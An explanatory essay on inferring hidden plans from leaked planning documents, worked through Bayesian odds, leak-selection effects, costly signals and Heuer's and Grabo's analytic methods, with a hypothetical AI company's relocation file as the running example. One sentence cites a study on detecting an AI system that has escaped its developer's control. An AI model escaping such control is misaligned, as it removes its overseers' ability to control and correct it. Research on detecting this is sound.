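# Inferring Hidden Plans from Undisclosed Planning Documents and Exercises in AI Development and Governance

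## What are outsiders trying to infer, and from what kinds of document?

AI companies, and the governments that regulate AI or compete over it, do much of their planning in private. They keep files on what they would do if a law passed, a model leaked or a rival pulled ahead, and they rehearse crises with their own staff. Some of this material reaches outsiders through leaks, lawsuits, freedom-of-information requests and press stories, such as those of October 2026 on the AI companies' crisis exercises. Outsiders then try to infer whether the organisation has decided to do what the material describes or has only considered it, a question military intelligence officers have argued over for a century.

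A hidden plan is a course of action that an organisation has decided on and conceals from those it affects. This definition excludes publicly announced decisions and secret files on options nobody has chosen, even if those files look alarming.

Suppose a legislature is debating a bill that would require a licence for large AI training runs, and a journalist obtains an AI company's file on moving its computing abroad if the bill passes. Does the file mean the company is leaving?

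### Capability, motive, contingency and intent

The file could contain evidence of four things. The first is capability, or what the company could do, given that it has the money, the chips and a landlord abroad with spare electricity. The second is motive, or why it might want to go, which here is that a licence would delay its products. The third is the contingency, or the event that would call for a response, which here is the passing of the bill. The fourth is intent, or what the company has decided to do. A leaked file can document the first three in detail without showing what the company has decided.

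In *From the Mind to the Feet*, a volume of essays from the US Air Force's university press, Kuznar, Astorino-Courtois and Canna (2011) define intent as "a determination to act in a certain way for a certain purpose". According to an encyclopedia entry from EPFL, the Swiss technical university, an intention consists of a plan of action and a commitment to carrying it out. People can admire a plan without committing themselves to it, so an outsider can have the complete plan and still have no evidence that anyone is committed to it.

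Frank Stech reviewed the successes and failures of intelligence analysis for the US Office of Naval Research. He wanted analysts to define intentions separately from motivations, goals and capabilities, according to *Political and Military Intention Estimation Technical Memorandum 80-1* (Nautilus Institute, 2012), a summary of his 1980 report. Analysts substitute the other three for intent because they are easier to observe. *Political and Military Intervention Estimation* (Stech, 1979) describes how this leads to overestimates, because observers assume that a rival means to build all the capability it can and add the rule "when in doubt, assume the worst".

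After the First World War, the American military tried to avoid the problem by leaving intent out of its estimates. Under its new doctrine, intelligence officers estimated what an enemy could do, and commanders planned against all of it. Kehm's *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates* recounts how one instructor argued for the doctrine with the example of a general who had changed his mind four times in a day and issued three different orders. Kehm adds that officers were still supposed to say which enemy actions were more probable, where they had evidence. Stech's *Estimates of Peacetime Soviet Naval Intentions* reports that by the 1950s military analysts were explicitly forbidden to estimate intentions, but that by about 1980 their superiors required estimates of both capabilities and intentions. Gary Schaub, a contributor to Kuznar and colleagues' volume, explains that a capability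 estimate leaves out the conditions under which anyone would use the capability, which are a political matter.

How much weight intent carries depends on how one models a threat. Kuznar and colleagues give two common formulas:

- threat = intent + capability
- threat = intent × capability × opportunity

If each term is scored from 0 to 1, an AI company with a capability of 0.9, an opportunity of 0.8 and no intent scores 0.9 under the sum and zero under the product. The product suits the relocation file better, because a company that could leave but doesn't intend to is staying.

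Intent is rarely a single fixed choice, though. Harry Foster, a retired Air Force colonel who wrote another of the essays, compares it to a road whose two edges mark the limits of what an actor is willing, as distinct from able, to do. That range can include conditional decisions, which are harder to classify. If the board has only asked what a move would involve, it does not intend to move. If it has resolved to move if the bill passes, it has made a conditional decision. If it meanwhile assures lawmakers that it will stay whatever they do, it has a hidden plan, even though the bill may fail and the chips may never leave.

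### A ladder of planning documents

Planning material ranges from idle talk to dated instructions, and an outsider should first establish where in that range a document falls. Titles are a poor guide to this. The U.S. Marine Corps doctrine manual *Planning*, for example, counts any product of planning as a plan, even an informal scheme.

| Rung | Who writes it, and why | Who approves it | What it shows about a decision |
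|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorm | A few staff, to collect options | Usually nobody | Somebody had the idea |
| Scenario exercise | A strategy or risk team, to see how people would respond | The manager who pays for the day | The event seemed worth staff time |
| Contingency plan | Planners, lawyers and engineers, to save time if the event comes | A department head or risk committee | Preparation, and no decision to act unless the plan has a binding trigger |
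| Operational plan | The managers who will carry it out, to settle who does what and when | Senior executives or the board | Very probably a decision, though a reversible one |
| Order with money and people attached | An executive with authority, to start the work | That executive, within limits the board has set | A decision, and the start of action |

At the lowest level, the relocation file is a page of notes listing options: sue, comply, train smaller models or move to Norway. At the next level, twenty people spend an afternoon acting as if the bill had passed at noon. This may be a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through their response to an invented crisis, or a wargame, in which people play the company, the regulator and the foreign host, and their decisions change what happens next.

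Canada's armed forces provided a real example from these lower rungs in January 2026. They had modelled a response to an American invasion, based on ambushes and hit-and-run attacks. AFP's *Canada military models response to US invasion* (2026) relayed the Globe and Mail's description of the model as "a conceptual and theoretical framework, not a military plan". The officials who spoke to the newspaper thought an invasion was unlikely.

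A contingency plan is a prepared response to an event that may never happen, and it can be written at different levels of detail. The U.S. Army War College's *Contingency Plans* starts with a commander's estimate, which sets out several possible courses of action. A base plan adds the main forces and a timeline. A concept plan is more detailed but may still need considerable expansion or alteration before it can become an order. For the AI company, these would be a comparison of five countries, a plan for one country with a rough schedule, and a draft with cable routes and export licences, all beginning with "if the bill passes".

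An operational plan has an owner, a budget, a date and authority to act. For example, a named vice-president might have $400 million and a first shipment due on 1 March. The order would be accompanied by a signed lease, freight contracts and engineers who have sold their houses.

The decision usually comes between the contingency plan and the operational plan, and American military doctrine deliberately separates planning from deciding. Planners help the president and the defense secretary decide when, where and how to use force, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*. The 2017 edition of the doctrine, *Joint Planning*, requires commands to offer several feasible options, so a leaked option may have alternatives that were not leaked. An AI company may keep its compliance and litigation files together.

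Real cases are harder to place. In September 2025, SFist's *OpenAI Rumored to Be Considering Move Out of California* (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI executives were discussing leaving the state as a "last-ditch" way to save the company's restructuring. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* reported a spokesperson's reply that there were no concrete plans to move. Both statements can be true, because discussion belongs on the bottom rung and a denial of concrete plans, if honest, excludes the top two rungs but not a contingency file.

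The ladder has two weaknesses. A founder can make a decision in conversation and leave no written record. An executive can also approve a plan as competent work without approving the action it describes, so a signature is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Planning for what nobody wants

Organisations prepare for unwelcome events mainly because improvising is worse. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, gave this reason in September 2026 for having studied the possibility of American military action. Global News' *Carney says he studied risk of U.S.-led military action in NYT interview* reports that he called it "extreme tail risk" and not his base case, but said that failing to prepare would be irresponsible. Planners also learn from the work. President Eisenhower said that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything". The Alexander Hamilton Society explains this as meaning that the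 details of a peacetime plan go stale, while the solutions found along the way can be adapted.

Organizations may also write plans for less principled reasons. Schaub separates actions that leaders aim at outsiders from actions they aim at their own members, and the relocation file may be the second kind, written mainly because a director asked for it. Foster lists trial balloons and feints among the tactics that mask true intent, and the company may have wanted the journalist to have the file in order to frighten lawmakers.

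War Plan Red, the American plan for war with the British Empire, shows how far a government can develop a plan for a war it does not want. Major (1998) writes in *War Plan Red* that all the great powers made contingency plans for war with each other. Washington gave each of its plans a colour, such as Orange for Japan and Green for Mexico. War Plan Red was based on Britain's capabilities, with almost no regard to its intent. In February 1928 an army spokesman judged war with Britain "highly improbable in the near future" but still wanted the scenario thought through, because only British sea power could carry an attack to the continental United States and because Canada lay so close to the industrial north-east.

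The plan called for troops to capture Montreal and Quebec, take bridgeheads to protect Detroit and the Niagara power stations, and cut the Canadian Pacific Railway at Winnipeg. Marines would seize Jamaica, the Bahamas and Bermuda. The secretaries of war and the navy approved the plan in 1930 without the president's approval, which was not required.

A British spy who obtained War Plan Red in 1931 would have had a secret, detailed and approved American plan for invading Canada, but the forces to carry it out were not in place. In the summer of 1930 the regular army had 102,700 officers and men at home, while the mobilisation plan that went with Red called for 4.6 million. The fleet was in the Pacific to deter Japan. Major concludes that Red was little more than a theoretical test of the mobilisation plan. The army's chief of staff declared Red obsolete in October 1936, and in May 1939 a senior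 naval planner called it "largely useless work".

Decades later, the State Department protested the plan's declassification, calling the plan a "very embarrassing item diplomatically". History News Network dates the declassification to 1974, and American Heritage to November 1975. American Heritage also describes the papers as plans for an invasion of Britain, but by Major's account the army was to invade Canada, and an idea for a landing on the Irish coast never made the final version.

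Red is only mildly reassuring, however, because Orange came out of the same planning system and the United States did go to war with Japan. A reader with only the two plans would probably have struggled to say which war would happen.

### Who is reading, and what a mistake costs

Journalists read planning documents to decide whether they have a story, and courts read them to decide what a party meant to do. Regulators want to know whether a company is about to get around a rule. Rival states look for programmes they would have to match, and researchers look for patterns across many organisations. The public mostly gets the material second-hand and has to decide whom to believe.

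Any of these outsiders can infer a plan that doesn't exist or miss a real one. Ian Bradbury, who has worked on contingency planning for improbable scenarios, argues in *The Reality Behind a US Invasion* that the Canadian story was a case of the first error, because headlines presented ordinary modelling as evidence of impending conflict. Israel's leaders made the second error in 1973. The Nautilus Institute recounts that they had reports of Arab troop mobilisations, but the attack still surprised them because the analysis of Arab intentions was ambiguous.

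False alarms and misses harm different readers in different ways. A newspaper that wrongly announces the AI company's departure prints a correction and may face a lawsuit, while one that misses the story may lose it to a competitor. A court that wrongly finds intent punishes an innocent party. A miss is usually worse for a regulator, which cannot easily inspect computers that have already left the country. A rival state has reason to fear both errors, because a miss leaves it behind and a false alarm can start a race. Stech found the same split inside governments. Intelligence agencies consider failing to warn a serious error, while the leaders they serve are more concerned about false alarms, so the agencies warn often and the leaders dismiss the warnings as hedging.

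How probable a hidden plan must be before an outsider acts on it should depend on how harmful each kind of error would be. Let p be the probability that the plan exists, F the harm from acting on a false alarm and M the harm from a miss. If acting in time prevents M, it is worth acting when p × M > (1 − p) × F, which simplifies to p > F / (F + M). A regulator who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a needless inspection should therefore send inspectors whenever p is above 10 per cent. The threshold rises to 90 per cent for a court that thinks a wrongful finding is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

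How bad each kind of error would be determines the threshold for acting, but has no bearing on p, the probability that there is a hidden plan. People who assume the worst confuse the two, and raise their estimate of p because they fear missing a real plan. Only evidence should raise that estimate, in proportion to its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if there is a hidden plan divided by its probability if there is none.

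Stech also noticed that observers tend to attribute another party's hostile behaviour to its character and overlook their own part in provoking it. Lawmakers reading the relocation file could make this mistake, because the company is preparing for a bill they wrote. If they take the file as proof of bad faith and toughen the bill in response, they give the company a stronger motive to leave.

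## How much should one planning document change an outsider's mind?

To work out how probable a hidden plan is, an outsider who has read the relocation file needs the file's likelihood ratio and a starting estimate of the probability. Bayes' rule, a method for reasoning from an observed event back to its probable causes, combines the two. The CIA had tried the rule on questions of war and peace by the mid-1970s, and two of the agency's analysts wrote clear accounts of how it works and what problems arise in using it.

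### Bayes' rule and the relocation file

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a hidden plan are the probability that it exists divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9. In words:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the outsider's odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick relates them as R = P × L, where R is the revised (posterior) odds, P is the prior odds and L is the likelihood ratio.

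H is the hypothesis that there is a hidden plan, E is the evidence, and the vertical bar means "given".

- P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)
- P(not H | E) = P(not H) × P(E | not H) / P(E)
- Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(E): P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in ten AI companies facing such a bill has secretly decided to move. A relocation file exists at 90 per cent of those companies, and at 60 per cent of the companies with no plan to move, because careful lawyers prepare one as a precaution. The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, so finding a file raises the odds that a company has decided to move from 1:9 to 1.5:9. That is an increase in probability from 10 per cent to about 14 per cent.

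Counting companies gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 companies, 100 plan to leave, and 90 of those have a file. The other 900 have no plan to leave, but 540 of them have a file too. Anyone holding a file is therefore looking at one of 630 companies, of which 90, or one in seven, plan to leave.

Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, works through a similar case from the Middle East. An analyst puts the chance that Israel is planning a major offensive against Syria within 30 days at 10 per cent. Israel's finance minister then says on the radio that the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks the remark 99 per cent likely if Israel is planning an attack and 80 per cent likely if it isn't, so the estimate rises to 12 per cent. The rise is small because Israeli finance ministers had reason to talk that way in any case.

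A signed lease on a foreign data centre is much stronger evidence than the file. Suppose half the companies with a plan have signed one, against 2 per cent of those without. That ratio of 25 would bring the probability to 74 per cent on its own, or 81 per cent when multiplied by the 1.5 from the file. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends taking logarithms so that strengths of evidence add instead of multiplying, and on that scale the lease is equivalent to about eight independent files.

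Readers tend to give the file more weight than this, especially if it includes details such as cable routes and a timetable. The CIA's analysts noticed this effect in themselves. According to *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, building a detailed scenario for an event makes the event easier to imagine and so seem more probable. Reading someone else's scenario probably has much the same effect. But detail raises the likelihood ratio only if companies with a hidden plan write more of it than companies without one, and careful planners with nothing to hide also include details like these.

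### The worst of 200 files

So far the calculation has ignored how the file reached the reader. Leakers don't pick files at random. Suppose a leaker searches 200 files and publishes the most alarming one, and that any single file has a 5 per cent chance of looking alarming if the company has a hidden plan and a 1 per cent chance if it has none. A reader who ignores this selection uses a ratio of 5 to 1 and puts the chance of a hidden plan at 36 per cent.

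The reader has learned only that at least one of 200 files looked alarming. If there is a plan, the chance that none of them does is 0.95 to the power of 200, which is practically zero. If there isn't, it is 0.99 to the power of 200, or 13 per cent. At least one alarming file therefore turns up almost always with a plan and 87 per cent of the time without one. The right likelihood ratio is about 1.15, which raises the probability of a plan from 10 per cent to about 11.

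| Files searched | Chance of an alarming file, with a plan | Chance of an alarming file, without a plan | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a plan, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 4.2 | 32% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 2.3 | 21% |
| 200 | almost 100% | 87% | 1.15 | 11% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1.00 | 10% |

Selection weakens evidence much less when organisations without a plan almost never produce it. If only one file in 10,000 at such a company contained, say, a board resolution to leave, the most incriminating of 200 files would still have a likelihood ratio of about 50, which would raise a reader's probability of a plan from 10 per cent to 85 per cent.

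To correct for selection, a reader has to know how the leaker chose what to release. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a coin that lands one way two-thirds of the time, though nobody knows which way. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the reporter would have announced those three flips whatever they showed, the probability that the coin favours heads rises from 50 per cent to 89. If the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability falls to 6 per cent.

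A leaker could help readers in the same way by publishing every alarming file along with the number of files searched. In the example above, a company with a plan would have about ten alarming files in 200, compared with about two for a company without one. Finding five would leave the estimate at 10 per cent, while finding four would lower it to 2 per cent and finding seven would raise it to 75 per cent. These figures assume the files are independent of each other, so real files would change the estimate less, but the number of alarming files can still matter more than how bad the worst one looks.

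People allow for selective disclosure, but not enough. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) had 414 students play a game with an urn that was either red or yellow. A sender knew the urn's colour, saw some lettered balls from it and chose which to show a receiver. The sender earned more the more confident the receiver was that the urn was red. In the red urn, 45 per cent of the balls had the letter A, compared with 10 per cent in the yellow urn.

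When the sender had a single ball and it was an A, receivers on average put the chance of a red urn at 82 per cent, which is what Bayes' rule gives. When the sender could choose from 50 balls, receivers who saw an A still answered 64 per cent. If every sender had shown their best ball, the right answer would have been about 50 per cent, because even a yellow urn almost always yields an A in 50 draws. Some senders with a yellow urn held back their good balls, apparently because they disliked misleading people, so the right answer was a little higher. Receivers in this version still guessed about ten percentage points too high on average.

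Seeing more of the evidence helps much only if the pool is small. Farina and colleagues measured how closely an ideal receiver's guesses would have correlated with the urn's true colour. Letting senders show three balls instead of one raised the correlation from 0.43 to 0.82 when they chose from ten balls, but only from 0.38 to 0.39 when they chose from 50. A journalist who asks a leaker for two more files from an archive of thousands should not expect to learn much from them.

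Selection can also make evidence more informative. *Strategic sample selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows mathematically that the highest results from a large sample can be more or less informative than the same number of random ones, depending on how the data are distributed. An outsider can be quite reassured if a hostile leaker has searched the whole archive and the worst file is a routine tax memo.

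### Five documents from one meeting

Suppose that the leak contains an agenda, a slide deck, a cost table, the minutes and a follow-up email, all about relocation and all from one meeting, and that the reader gives each a ratio of 1.5. Once the slides exist, the agenda and the minutes almost certainly exist too, whether or not the company has decided anything, so they add practically nothing and the probability stays near 14 per cent. Multiplying the five ratios, as if the documents were independent, would give 7.6 and raise the probability to 46 per cent.

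The general rule is to judge each new item given the items already counted. If A is the slide deck and B the minutes, the ratio for B is P(B | A, H) / P(B | A, not H). The minutes would have a high ratio if they recorded a vote to leave, because the slides don't make such a vote likely at a company with no plan. Minutes that only confirm that someone presented the slides have a ratio of about 1.

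Even the 81 per cent for the file and the lease depends on an assumption of this kind. Multiplying 1.5 by 25 is valid only if, among companies with a plan and among companies without one, having a file makes a company no more likely to sign a lease. If every company that signs a foreign lease writes a relocation file first, the file adds no evidence beyond the lease, and the two together give a probability of 74 per cent.

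When Schweitzer's analysts thought that two items overlapped, they rated only one of them. Without such a rule, people often count both. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) gave people estimates from sources that partly repeated one another, as news outlets do. On a scale where 0 means allowing fully for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it, they report a median score of 0.68, against 0.05 for a group whose sources were independent. In a simpler version of the task the median fell to zero, so people seem able to make the correction when the overlap is easy to see. It is harder to see when ten newspapers report the same leaked slide deck, particularly if each cites "documents" without saying which.

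Earlier evidence can also weaken later evidence by changing what "no plan" means. Zlotnick gives the example of a great power that threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. The troop movements were weak evidence of invasion at the time, though they look strong in hindsight, because the threats had already persuaded analysts that the only alternative to invasion was heavy pressure just short of it. A government applying that pressure would also move troops, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

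The lease has the same weakness. The 2 per cent figure could be an average over companies that have only written a file, 1 per cent of which sign leases, and companies that are bluffing to frighten lawmakers, 10 per cent of which do. If the reader then learns that the company is running a pressure campaign, the relevant figure is 10 per cent, and the lease's ratio drops from 25 to 5.

### Where a base rate can come from

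The prior of 10 per cent was invented, and a real one is hard to find because there is no table of how often companies with relocation files relocate. According to the foreword to Kuznar and colleagues' volume on intent, almost everyone agrees that intent is important, but no coherent body of research addresses it.

An outsider can estimate a base rate by listing similar cases, such as companies that threatened to leave a state or country over a new law, and counting how many left. The result depends on which companies count as similar. A list of AI companies would be very short, while a list of all companies would include factories that can't move and holding companies that can move easily. Either list would omit firms that prepared quietly and stayed, since nobody heard about them. Reporting the results for both a narrow and a broad list is more honest than choosing one.

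Another way to set the prior is to ask people who know the subject. Schweitzer's analysts each chose their own starting probabilities, generally giving between 70 and 95 per cent to the hypothesis that Syria, Israel and Egypt planned no major hostilities within 30 days. He defends this practice with a 1937 study in which Frank Klingberg asked 220 people knowledgeable about world affairs to rate the chance of war within ten years for 88 pairs of states. Their ratings correlated highly with the alignments and order of entry in the Second World War. Whatever its source, the prior must not be zero, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero and no evidence could change it.

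The likelihood ratio depends partly on how often innocent organisations produce the same evidence. When CIA analysts used Bayes' rule to identify military units in photographs, they started with educated guesses about how often each type of unit had, for example, ten tanks together, and later checked those guesses against known units. Outsiders could similarly use corporate archives that courts have opened to count how many companies had contingency plans they never used. This would be worth doing because the file's value as evidence depends heavily on this figure. If only 5 per cent of companies without a plan wrote relocation files, instead of 60 per cent, the ratio would be 18 and the file alone would bring the probability to 67 per cent.

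The table shows how the answer changes with the prior.

| Prior | After the file | After the file and the lease |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 43% |
| 10% | 14% | 81% |
| 30% | 39% | 94% |
| 50% | 60% | 97% |

The regulator, who should send inspectors if the probability is above 10 per cent, can act on the file and the lease together from any prior in this table. That evidence isn't enough for the court, which needs 90 per cent, because its verdict would depend on whether its prior was 10 per cent or 30. The file alone changes the regulator's decision only if the regulator was already close to the threshold.

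Doubts about whether the evidence is genuine can matter more than the prior. Suppose the reader has only an anonymous report of a lease, and such reports appear for 5 per cent of companies that have signed nothing. Even if every real lease is reported, the ratio drops from 25 to 7.6, and the report supports a probability of 46 per cent, rather than the 74 per cent that a confirmed lease would support. Zlotnick warns that people judge a report's accuracy partly by whether they already believe its conclusion. Analysts who thought the Soviet Union would never be foolish enough to put missiles in Cuba had trouble believing refugees who said they had seen some.

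Evidence also loses value with age, since an organisation can decide in March to do what it had rejected in January. Some facts affect a decision without resulting from it. Senators may warn companies not to leave more often when those companies are leaving, but a warning may also persuade the company to stay, so it shouldn't automatically raise the estimate that the company will leave. For cases like this, Zlotnick suggests imagining even odds before the warning and asking directly what the odds should be after it, then using the answer as the likelihood ratio.

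### Signals, indices and costs

The lease is strong evidence because few companies would pay for one without meaning to use it. Political scientists have studied the general problem for decades, mostly with governments in mind. Robert Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) distinguishes signals, which are statements of intention that are easy to make, from indices, which are too difficult to fake or too much a part of what the actor is. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, writes that scholars now usually call these "cheap talk" and "costly signals". The place where the company has bought ten years of electricity is an index, whereas a press release about its love of its home state is a signal.

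The newer terms don't quite fit hidden plans. A company sends a costly signal to make people believe something, but a company that is secretly leaving doesn't want anyone to see the lease. Costly signalling applies more directly to public statements, such as a threat to leave if the bill passes. Lawmakers know that the company would make this threat even if it planned to stay.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways leaders can make such statements believable. They can tie their hands by creating a political penalty that they will suffer at home if they don't follow through, an idea that *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces to the economist Thomas Schelling in the 1950s. They can also sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) points out that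 these methods differ both in when leaders bear the loss and in whether it depends on their later conduct, which makes two other mechanisms possible.

| Type of cost | When it falls | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example for a threat to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | A non-refundable deposit on a foreign site |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the company pays if it stays | A public vow to shareholders that it will go |
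| Instalment cost | Later | No | Ten years of unavoidable payments for foreign electricity |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, the company recovers some of it by leaving | Cooling equipment built for the foreign site |

In Quek's experiments, all four types of costly signal made a threat more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did when it was low. Quek also notes that real acts usually mix the types. A lease does, since the tenant has already spent the deposit, owes rent every month, and can now move more cheaply.

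Even a costly signal separates sincere actors from deceivers only if sending it is worthwhile for the sincere actors but not for the deceivers. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this to a country that expects powerful AI to give it overwhelming superiority and wants to assure its rivals that it won't use that superiority against them. An aggressive country gains more from being believed than a restrained one, because it can then attack later, so it will accept any sunk cost that a restrained country would.

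A company's promise to stay can also fail to reveal its plans. Suppose it spends $50 million on a new local campus to reassure lawmakers, who then soften the bill. If the softer bill is worth $100 million to a company that is staying and $200 million to one that needs a quiet year to move its chips, both will build the campus. The foreign lease is much better evidence of a company's plans, since it is useful to a company that is leaving and mostly a waste of money for one that isn't.

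Budgets, hiring and contracts are usually better evidence of a plan than prose because they commit the company's money. To open a foreign site in Oslo, for example, a company has to take money from other budgets, pay new engineers and sign a lease that the landlord can enforce in court. These steps also involve people outside the company, who may confirm them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect that an AI system has escaped its developer's control, lists as possible signs any shifts in a lab's public hiring, procurement or research that don't fit its stated roadmap, but notes that some of the most useful data, such as unusual allocations of computing power inside the lab, are not public.

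Spending is good evidence of a plan only if the amount is large for the organisation concerned. A $2 million deposit would be a serious commitment for a start-up, but a large AI company might pay it just to keep the option open. Job advertisements cost almost nothing. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) asks how easily someone could send a signal without doing what it stands for, and how its meaning shifts as people respond to perverse incentives. If companies learn that lawmakers count foreign job advertisements, those bluffing about leaving can post more of them, and those that do plan to leave can recruit through an agency instead. Some signals are also unintentional. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that companies may see the costs of a signal differently from governments, and that officials can misread signals when they lack the context.

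Public statements and internal files are both weak evidence, for different reasons. A deceiver can make public statements as easily as anyone else. Nobody writes internal files to persuade outsiders, unless they expect a leak or a lawsuit, but careful organisations write such files whether or not they have decided anything. The exception is a document that records the decision itself. Even a one-sentence board minute resolving to leave would outweigh the lease, if it were genuine.

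### The objection that the numbers are invented

Nobody has measured either figure, the 60 per cent of companies that write relocation files without meaning to leave or the 2 per cent that sign leases. Zlotnick reports that critics inside the CIA made this objection about their own work. They argued that analysts were bound to disagree about the exact figure for any item, and that people who think in words find it very hard to express a belief as precisely as a number implies.

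He answers that analysts who avoid numbers disagree just as much, only less visibly, and that people have put numbers on their beliefs for as long as they have made bets. A reader who calls the relocation file "damning" is also making an estimate, because the word implies that companies without a plan rarely write such files. Leaving that claim unstated does not make it better supported. Analysis of competing hypotheses, an intelligence method that checks each item of evidence against each explanation, requires the same comparison even when the analyst uses no figures.

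This reply answers anyone who thinks that leaving the numbers out avoids the problem, but it doesn't make the numbers right. A posterior of 81 per cent looks more scientific than it is. Schweitzer saw a constant temptation to read more precision into the figures than they had. He also caught a few analysts choosing their inputs to get the result they wanted, mostly when their names appeared beside their estimates. Reporting a range is a partial defence. With priors between 2 and 30 per cent and the other inputs fixed, the file and the lease together support anything from 43 to 94 per cent, and giving that range is more accurate than giving 81 per cent alone.

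Putting numbers on the judgement helps readers find where they disagree. Suppose one reader of the relocation file arrives at 14 per cent and another at 67. In the example, they differ only about how many companies with no plan to leave would write such a file. The first reader assumes 60 per cent and the second 5 per cent. They may seem to disagree about the company's honesty, but they could settle the matter by asking some corporate lawyers. Zlotnick concedes that more evidence backed by documented probabilities could contribute more to sound conclusions than any formal logic.

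## Which methods do analysts use to weigh such evidence, and do they work?

Most working analysts compare explanations by following written procedures, without calculating odds. A 2004 US law made such procedures compulsory in intelligence work after the attacks of September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq exposed serious failures. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) recount this history in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* and complain that agencies adopted most of the procedures because they looked sensible, with little effort to test them.

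### Heuer's matrix

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from settling on the first explanation that fits. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he calls it "a surprisingly effective, proven process" and recommends it for controversial questions because it leaves a record of what the analysts considered.

Suppose the leak from the AI company contains the relocation file, some invoices and some emails. An analyst would apply Heuer's eight steps as follows.

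1. List the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues who disagree. Here the company may have decided to leave, it may have prepared for a bill it hopes will fail, or one employee may have written up a favourite idea.
2. List the evidence, including things that ought to be there and aren't.
3. Put the explanations in columns and the evidence in rows, then work across each row, rating how well the item fits each explanation.
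4. Delete items that fit every explanation equally well, and reconsider the list of explanations.
5. Rank the explanations by how much evidence counts against them.
6. Find the few items on which the ranking depends, and check them again.
7. Report how likely every explanation is, including the losers.
8. Name future events that would change the ranking.

In the version Mandel and colleagues describe, the ratings run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), and the analyst adds up only the negative ones.

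| Evidence | Decided plan | Contingency plan | One author's idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file includes cable routes and a timetable | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Lawyers, engineers and accountants each wrote a chapter | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| The finance department paid for surveys of two sites | +2 | +1 | −2 |
| Every step begins "if the bill passes" | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| The company has not applied to export its chips, though the timetable required it by January | −2 | +1 | +1 |
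| Sum of the negative ratings | −3 | 0 | −4 |

The analyst removes the cable routes at step 4, a useful correction for anyone impressed by their detail. The contingency-plan hypothesis ranks first and the lone-author hypothesis last. At step 6, the analyst should notice how much the result depends on the missing export application. If the company could have applied through a subsidiary that nobody checked, that row has no value as evidence, and the decided plan's score improves to −1. The only remaining evidence against it would be the word "if", which a board that had made a conditional decision would also use.

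Ignoring the positive ratings can produce odd results. Suppose one hypothesis has four ratings of +2 and one of −2, and another has three zeros, a +1 and a −1. The second ranks higher under the method, though almost no evidence supports it. Mandel and colleagues, who give this example, suspect that the method rests on a misreading of Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. Popper was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. A single fact that doesn't fit rarely refutes a specific claim, such as the claim that one company has decided to move.

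The signed lease shows the problem with this. An analyst who adds it to the matrix might rate it +2 for a decided plan and −2 for the other two explanations. The contingency plan would still win, by −2 to −3. Suppose the "if" wording appears at 60 per cent of companies with a decided plan and 95 per cent of those with only a contingency file, and the application is missing at 20 and 95 per cent respectively. Together with the lease's likelihood ratio of 25, these figures favour a decided plan over a contingency plan by 3.3 to 1. The probability of a decided plan is then 77 per cent if the analyst starts from even odds, and 27 per cent if the analyst starts from 10 per cent. The matrix puts the contingency plan first in both cases because it doesn't account for the base rate.

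Heuer's term "consistent" is also vague, because it could refer to the probability of the evidence given the explanation or the probability of the explanation given the evidence. In the earlier example, the first was 90 per cent and the second was 14 per cent for the same file.

### Grabo's lists of steps

Heuer's last step, naming events to watch for, was the core of an older method. Cynthia Grabo, who spent decades in American warning intelligence, described it in a classified handbook in the early 1970s. The US military's intelligence college published the handbook in 2002 as *Anticipating Surprise*. By "indicator", Grabo means a step that an adversary would be expected to take before attacking. Analysts list these steps beforehand and then look for signs that any of them is under way.

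Grabo drew indicators from logic, from knowledge of how the particular adversary operates, and from what it did before earlier wars. For the AI company, one indicator from logic is its need for electricity. An analyst might also know that the company always sends the same two engineers to inspect a new site, or that it offered staff transfers three months before an earlier move. A short list could look like this, with invented dates and findings.

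| Indicator | Expected before the move | Would a company with only a contingency file do it? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal comparison of host countries | 18 months | Often | Seen |
| New power supply at a foreign site | 12 months | Sometimes, for ordinary growth | Seen |
| Application to export chips already in use | 6 months | Rarely | Looked for, not found |
| Transfer offers to engineers | 3 months | Rarely | No way of checking |

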